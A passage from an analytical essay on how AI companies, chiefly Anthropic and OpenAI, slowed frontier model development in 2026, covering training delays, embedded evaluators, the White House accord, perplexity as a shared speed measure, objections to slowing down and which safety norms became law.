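OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. The public therefore waited less than two months longer for a new version than the company had planned. The delay may have given OpenAI time to fix a serious problem, but it did not become a lasting halt.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. In StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reproduces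 the passage, one commenter thought the headlines had missed other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from improving models to making them safe. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved and more than 100 other employees were following, and that smaller experiments continued, so Anthropic would recover some of the lost time.

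Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each AI system helps build a better one. If a company trains such a model every four months, a 14-day wait takes up about 12% of the time between models, whereas the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would take up between half and three quarters.

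*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the waiting period. The post accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because it told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

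| Measure | What the company gives up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delayed training run | At least six weeks | The statement to investors, but not the dates |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Two weeks of capability research with each new model | Little, unless evaluators inside the company report on it |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic | Some secrecy | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
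| The White House accord | The cost of controls, audits and reviews | Whether the companies meet their deadlines |

The companies have only partly kept their promise about evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and access turned out to be expensive and annoying. In *AI #197* he describes OpenAI's arrangement as "at least some form" of embedded evaluation. Even limited access is more useful than an announcement nobody can check, because an evaluator could still expose a problem that the company would have kept quiet.

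The accord now at least has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board review by then. A company that misses a deadline will do so publicly but will face no penalty under the accord.

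### Measuring how fast everyone is going

Companies can hardly agree to slow down together if they cannot compare their speeds. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. It shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the N correct pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

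perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model might always give it one in eight and have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published its own figures over time and asked other companies to do the same.

Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. The difference can be large even when two models predict equally well. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one in 16, for a perplexity of 16. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one in four, the whole word still has a probability of one in 16, but the perplexity is 4. To make their figures comparable, companies would have to use the same text and count in the same units, such as letters.

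Even a perfect comparison of perplexity would show how well models had learned from text, not how dangerous they had become. OpenAI's published figures were for base models, which had not yet had the training that teaches them to carry out long tasks, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still produce a much more capable agent. But a shared measure would help with the problem that Askell and colleagues identified in their game, where companies may keep an agreement but be unable to prove it.

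### The case against slowing down

Several of the most powerful people in the industry and government opposed any slowdown. Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI and that there was no second place in the race with China. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of AI escaping control and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies might use safety to win rules that keep competitors out, but he was also investigating several AI companies.

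Amodei opposes a complete halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's reasons as the chance that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, the good that AI could do, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would, his main objection is practical and better ways of checking compliance could answer it, but if not, competition with China matters less to his position than it seems.

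ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown in American AI would slow Chinese AI too, contrary to the common assumption that China would keep its pace and overtake. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

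These are estimates, and a wrong one could do serious harm. But they are at least about the right question, how a rival would respond. The Manhattan Project's physicists had too little information to answer that question about Germany.

### Why companies began to hold back

The simplest explanation is that the incidents frightened the companies. This fits OpenAI well, since it slowed some of its training within weeks of the July attack, although competition was as strong as it had been in the spring. Accidents also made the threat of regulation more credible by leading to a Federal Trade Commission investigation and talk of new laws. Loke had found that this threat prompted several earlier cases of self-governance.

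Anthropic fits this pattern less well. Amodei said that no incident had caused the November delay. According to Tech Trenches, he also wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, giving up a significant part of its lead. Anthropic was therefore withholding a model before the July attack, even though it had dropped its promise to pause in February.

Decades of warnings and research made it easier for companies to respond. In 2009 the AAAI panel had no dangerous system to stop and no agreed way of recognising one. By 2026 companies had thresholds, staff who tested for them, and outside evaluators they could invite in. Many of these people and ideas came from the safety community. But the warnings were decades old, so they cannot explain why companies slowed down that summer rather than two years earlier. The warnings had also helped inspire some of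 the companies now competing to build the technology. Under Amodei's strategy, Anthropic builds some of the most capable systems itself in order to show rivals that responsible practices are possible and make them compete over safety.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei on how this competition can work. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Public opinion polls could not show this pressure from recruitment. However, Amodei is describing his own success, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in.

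The commercial explanation is that caution is good for business. Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the price rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Critics had further objections in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the bill.

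Amodei's published proposals do not look like an attempt to get easy protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. He would also let regulators block the release of a dangerous model, which could hurt Anthropic as much as any other company. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many distrust the industry. Even sincere proposals may help Anthropic, though, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones.

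Self-interest is most convincing as an explanation for what the companies left out. No signatory of the accord agreed to stop training at a particular level of danger or to let an outsider decide when to stop. The accidents seem to have determined when OpenAI slowed down, but both companies chose measures they could afford and could end on their own. Anthropic will face an early test in January 2027, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough.

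### Which norms became law

Publishing a safety framework is the practice that has gone furthest. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how to do so.

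The promise to stop has made much less progress. California requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but not to pause when a model crosses a threshold. The company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, about 0.001% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from selling shares in November. The European Commission has more power, since it can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

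In early December 2026, US federal law contained none of this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary system, ordered by Trump in June, for officials to examine the most capable models before release. A federal task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. The accord's signatories said only that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Amodei's proposals for waiting periods and limits on self-improvement had not become law anywhere.

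A law that makes companies keep their promises can also discourage them from making ambitious ones. A developer risks a penalty for breaking a promise in a legal document, but it can withdraw one made in a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz objects that a company can submit one set of rules to the government and treat another as the real rules.
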